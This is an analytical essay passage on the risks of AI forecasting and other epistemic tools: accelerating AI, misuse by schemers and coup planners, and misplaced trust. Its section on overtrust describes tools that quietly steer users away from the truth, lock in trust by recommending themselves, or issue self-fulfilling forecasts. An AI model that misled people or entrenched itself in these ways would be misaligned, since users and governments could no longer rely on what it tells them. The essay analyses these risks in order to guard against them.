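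In the earlier comparison of benefits and harms, this lowers b, the amount of risk that people remove by acting on the danger, because caution that lasts only until a competitor moves achieves little.

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 came from companies, lasted weeks or months, and mostly followed accidents. None of the cases here involves a government that slowed its own AI development because someone's analysis persuaded it to, which is the kind of case that would best support the reply.

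## Do the tools themselves speed up AI or help people misuse it?

Epistemic tools could do harm even if governments learned nothing from them about the value of AI. Work on the tools might bring powerful AI sooner. People might also use them to outwit others, or trust the tools when they are wrong.

### From better forecasts to faster AI

Qureshi describes two ways work on these tools could speed up dangerous AI. A successful tool adds to the general knowledge, excitement and investment around AI. Some tools may also need abilities that are risky in themselves. A system that predicts an action's effects well has part of what it needs to plan, and 80,000 Hours worries that AI systems that plan very well could disempower people.

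The excitement these tools create probably does little to speed up AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives automated negotiation as an example of a tool peripheral to AI progress. It might attract investors to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Qureshi likewise thinks any hype from these projects is insignificant compared with the billions already going into AGI.

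A crude calculation shows how small the effect could be. Suppose charities spend $100 million a year on epistemic tools, companies spend $725 billion a year on AI, and AGI is five years away. If every dollar speeds up AI equally, the tools bring AGI forward by about six hours. If a dollar spent on tools speeds up AI a hundred times as much as any other dollar, they bring it forward by 25 days.

But a good idea can be worth far more than it cost to develop. One example is the language-model design that Google published in 2017. If someone trying to build a better forecaster found a much better way to train AI systems to reason, the discovery could speed up AI even if the project's budget was small.

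Builders can reduce this risk by choosing tools that don't need dangerous abilities. Qureshi considers fact-checking much safer than strategic planning or persuasion. Builders may not need a language model to make forecasts from numerical data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

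Forethought concedes that some tools could speed up AI noticeably, for example if automating research in one field helps to automate it in another. It would weigh this harm against the benefit of having the tool earlier. Nobody knows the real figures, but if each month's delay to AGI lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, a tool that lowered the risk by 0.5 points would be worth building unless it brought AGI forward by more than two and a half months.

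The claim that this work is too small to speed up AI also weakens the case for doing it, because if market forces make its harm negligible, they may make its benefit negligible too. Forethought answers that a small acceleration can still matter if it comes at a crucial time or builds on itself, and that people should choose tools the market neglects.

Companies now build and buy AI forecasting systems. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy such systems. A charity that built another general-purpose forecaster would therefore probably do little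 to speed up AI, and little good. Qureshi sees much less commercial pressure to build systems that predict things nobody can trade on, or that help people reason about ethics.

### Good judgement where data is scarce

Those neglected tools raise a harder version of the speed objection. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, raised it in response to Goldhaber's proposal for trustworthy AI advisers. Today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. They can become superhuman at games, mathematics and programming, where developers can give them plenty of practice, but they lag in philosophy and long-term strategy, where developers can't.

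Dai asked whether anyone could achieve good reasoning in fields with little data without greatly increasing general AI capabilities. One way would be to make AI systems learn from as little data as people do, which he finds scary. He also asked how, if good reasoning does depend on such general advances, people working on it could avoid succeeding before the world was ready, for instance before researchers had solved alignment.

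Goldhaber agreed that good reasoning wouldn't outpace general capabilities without a special effort. He saw two options besides making AI learn more efficiently. People could spend heavily on collecting data and feedback about good reasoning on messy questions, though he had no ready examples of how. Or they could build scaffolding, software around existing models that gets better reasoning out of them. He thought scaffolding was less likely to improve the models themselves. He didn't say what should happen if neither option worked.

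Scaffolding helps with forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical AI superforecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports gains from averaging several runs, having a supervising model investigate disagreements between them, and correcting the result for known biases. These techniques don't change the underlying model, but developers could use similar scaffolding for other research, including research on AI. Hindustan Times also attributes much of the recent progress in AI forecasting to companies building larger models.

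Other evidence links forecasting to general ability. *ForecastBench* (2024) found a correlation of 0.68 between models' forecasting accuracy and their scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked 30 models to predict what would happen later in a computer strategy game and found a correlation of 0.48 between their accuracy and an index of general capability. These results support Dai's worry that general progress is the main route to better forecasts. They don't show that it is the only route, or that training a model to forecast makes it better at anything else.

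Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and used them to train a small model, rewarding it for accuracy and calibration. It then rivalled much larger models at forecasting, and its calibration also improved on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. Chandak and colleagues hope that larger training runs will make models better at seeking information and updating their beliefs, which they call long-standing challenges in the quest for general intelligence. That hope will alarm anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast.

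So far, though, the abilities that carry over look fairly harmless. A well-calibrated model can decline to answer when it is probably wrong, but that doesn't make it better at designing AI systems. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), training 12 models to produce random outcomes in the right proportions tended to make them worse at arithmetic problems. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model that had learned to judge scientific evidence still used probabilities sensibly in an unfamiliar field, but it lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses. This is reassuring for anyone worried that the tools will speed up AI, but it is discouraging about how well they will work, because a tool that judged the risk of losing control of AI would need that kind of knowledge.

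Companies already have enormous commercial reasons to develop AI that learns as efficiently as people, so a few researchers working on epistemic tools probably wouldn't make it arrive much sooner. But if good judgement does require such AI, the tools would arrive at about the same time as the dangerous systems. Qureshi warns that tools that arrive only after AGI may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Dai's question therefore gives at least as much reason to doubt that the tools would help in time as to doubt that they are safe.

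### A few users who mean harm

Forethought thinks the tools it calls "double-edged swords" could help unsavoury people at least as much as they help society at large. One of its two main fears is that the tools could make it easier to scheme, meaning to make plans that benefit the schemer at the expense of the wider world. A general planning a coup, for example, could run hundreds of simulations to find out when resistance would be weakest. The other is that, if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the people who can afford the most computing power could outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else.

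Forethought tentatively judges that the tools still do good overall, but gives no figures to support this. It has specific doubts about a tool that would analyse public information and report what the people in a news story may be trying to achieve. The tool could expose schemers, but the most important facts are often private, so people who know them would keep an advantage.

Besides recommending broad access, Qureshi replies that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that people may be more willing to cooperate if they expect AI to make resources abundant.

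The number of malicious users matters less than how much damage each can do. Suppose one user in a hundred means harm. The tool does harm overall if that person does more than 99 times as much damage as the average well-meaning user does good. This could easily happen, since most people would use a forecast to make slightly better decisions, while someone who used one to stage a successful coup could ruin a country for decades. People who want power over others may also be more willing than most to pay for the best tools.

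Rich users could buy more computing power to improve their forecasts, but the advantage may be limited. *FutureSim* (2026) tested the model GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. More computing power generally improved its accuracy, but the highest level did no better than the one below it. This was one model on one test, and other systems may behave differently. Money also buys data. According to Hindustan Times, the British start-up Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets. A government could add its own secret intelligence.

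Broad access would reduce these advantages, just as public news removed the gains of Hirshleifer's lone insider. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden says it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get very powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. An opposition party with a good tool might spot a plan to seize power if the planners had left enough public evidence.

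Broad access also reaches rival states. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. Giving everyone the same system would remove that fear, but it could also show rivals how close they are, which is dangerous when a small lead decides the race. A government that kept the best system to itself would be harder for its citizens to hold to account. Advocates of wide access therefore need to say which of these dangers worries them more.

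### Tools that people trust too much

Honest users can also do harm if a tool misleads them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers a future in which AI systems do much of the work of building epistemic tools, so anyone with enough computing power can quickly produce an impressive one. It describes two main risks. In "epistemic misalignment", a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing, because its builders couldn't tell correct answers from merely satisfying ones. In "trust lock-in", people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it, and better tools can't displace it. An early but mediocre system might cause this lock-in just by gaining a large following and recommending itself.

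Forethought worries less about misalignment in forecasting tools because their forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, except for forecasts of the distant future. But even a tool with a good record on questions with known answers can have a serious hidden fault.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested AI models' forecasts of quantities whose growth speeds up and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. Models that were stronger overall often did worse over long periods, because they predicted too much further growth. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median estimates were about seven million times too high. When Merrill and colleagues scored the models' numerical forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions, the stronger models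 looked better again.

Existing tests of AI forecasters mostly use yes-or-no questions, so a system could earn an excellent record and still have this fault. By some measures, AI progress has also been accelerating, and it might suddenly slow. A trusted tool might therefore persuade governments that AGI was closer than it was, and frighten them into a needless race. This is speculative, since Merrill and colleagues didn't test forecasts of AI. Telling the models what they were forecasting also fixed the problem for COVID-19, though not for hyperinflation.

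A forecast can also make itself come true if enough people trust it. Forethought mentions this only in a footnote, because it thinks the problem would become serious only if people trusted AI forecasters a great deal. But in a race between two governments, only those two need to trust the forecast. In the earlier example with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, each government would hold back only if it was at least 60 percent sure that the other would too. If both trusted an AI system's forecast of a 40 percent chance of restraint, both would race, whereas a forecast of 80 percent would lead both to hold back. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, although the 40 percent forecast would have helped to cause a disaster.

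Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, along with independent organisations that publish tests of them. Better tests could catch the fault that Merrill and colleagues found. They would be much less useful against self-fulfilling forecasts, which would pass because they come true.

### Which tool, and for whom

Some of these objections apply to almost any epistemic tool. A successful tool adds to the excitement about AI, and a tool that works better with more money favours the rich. Other objections depend on what the tool does. For example, Forethought thinks that tracing where a claim came from favours honest people, because a claim's origin is hard to fake. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the arguments and evidence above.

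| Tool | Risk of speeding up AI | Risk of misuse | Risk of misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking and tracing claims | Low | Fairly low | High; a widely trusted judge of truth is hard to replace |
| Short-range forecasting | Fairly low; companies already build it | High; users can gain at others' expense | Medium; events expose most errors, but not all |
| Long-range forecasting and scenario planning | Possibly high, if it needs better general reasoning | High; it could help a plotter as much as a minister | High; nobody can check the results for years |
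| Analysis of people's motives from public information | Low | Medium; it may expose schemers, but favours those with private information | Medium; a plausible theory may be wrong |

Long-range forecasting and scenario planning carry the most risk of speeding up AI or helping a plotter, and they are also the tools governments most need for decisions about AGI. Fact-checking carries much less of that risk, but a bad fact-checker that everyone trusts could be very hard to get rid of. So Forethought's favourable judgement of strategic-awareness tools as a group doesn't show whether a particular one is worth building. That also depends on who will use it. A fact-checker that anyone can inspect is much easier to justify than a long-range planning system that only one defence ministry can use.
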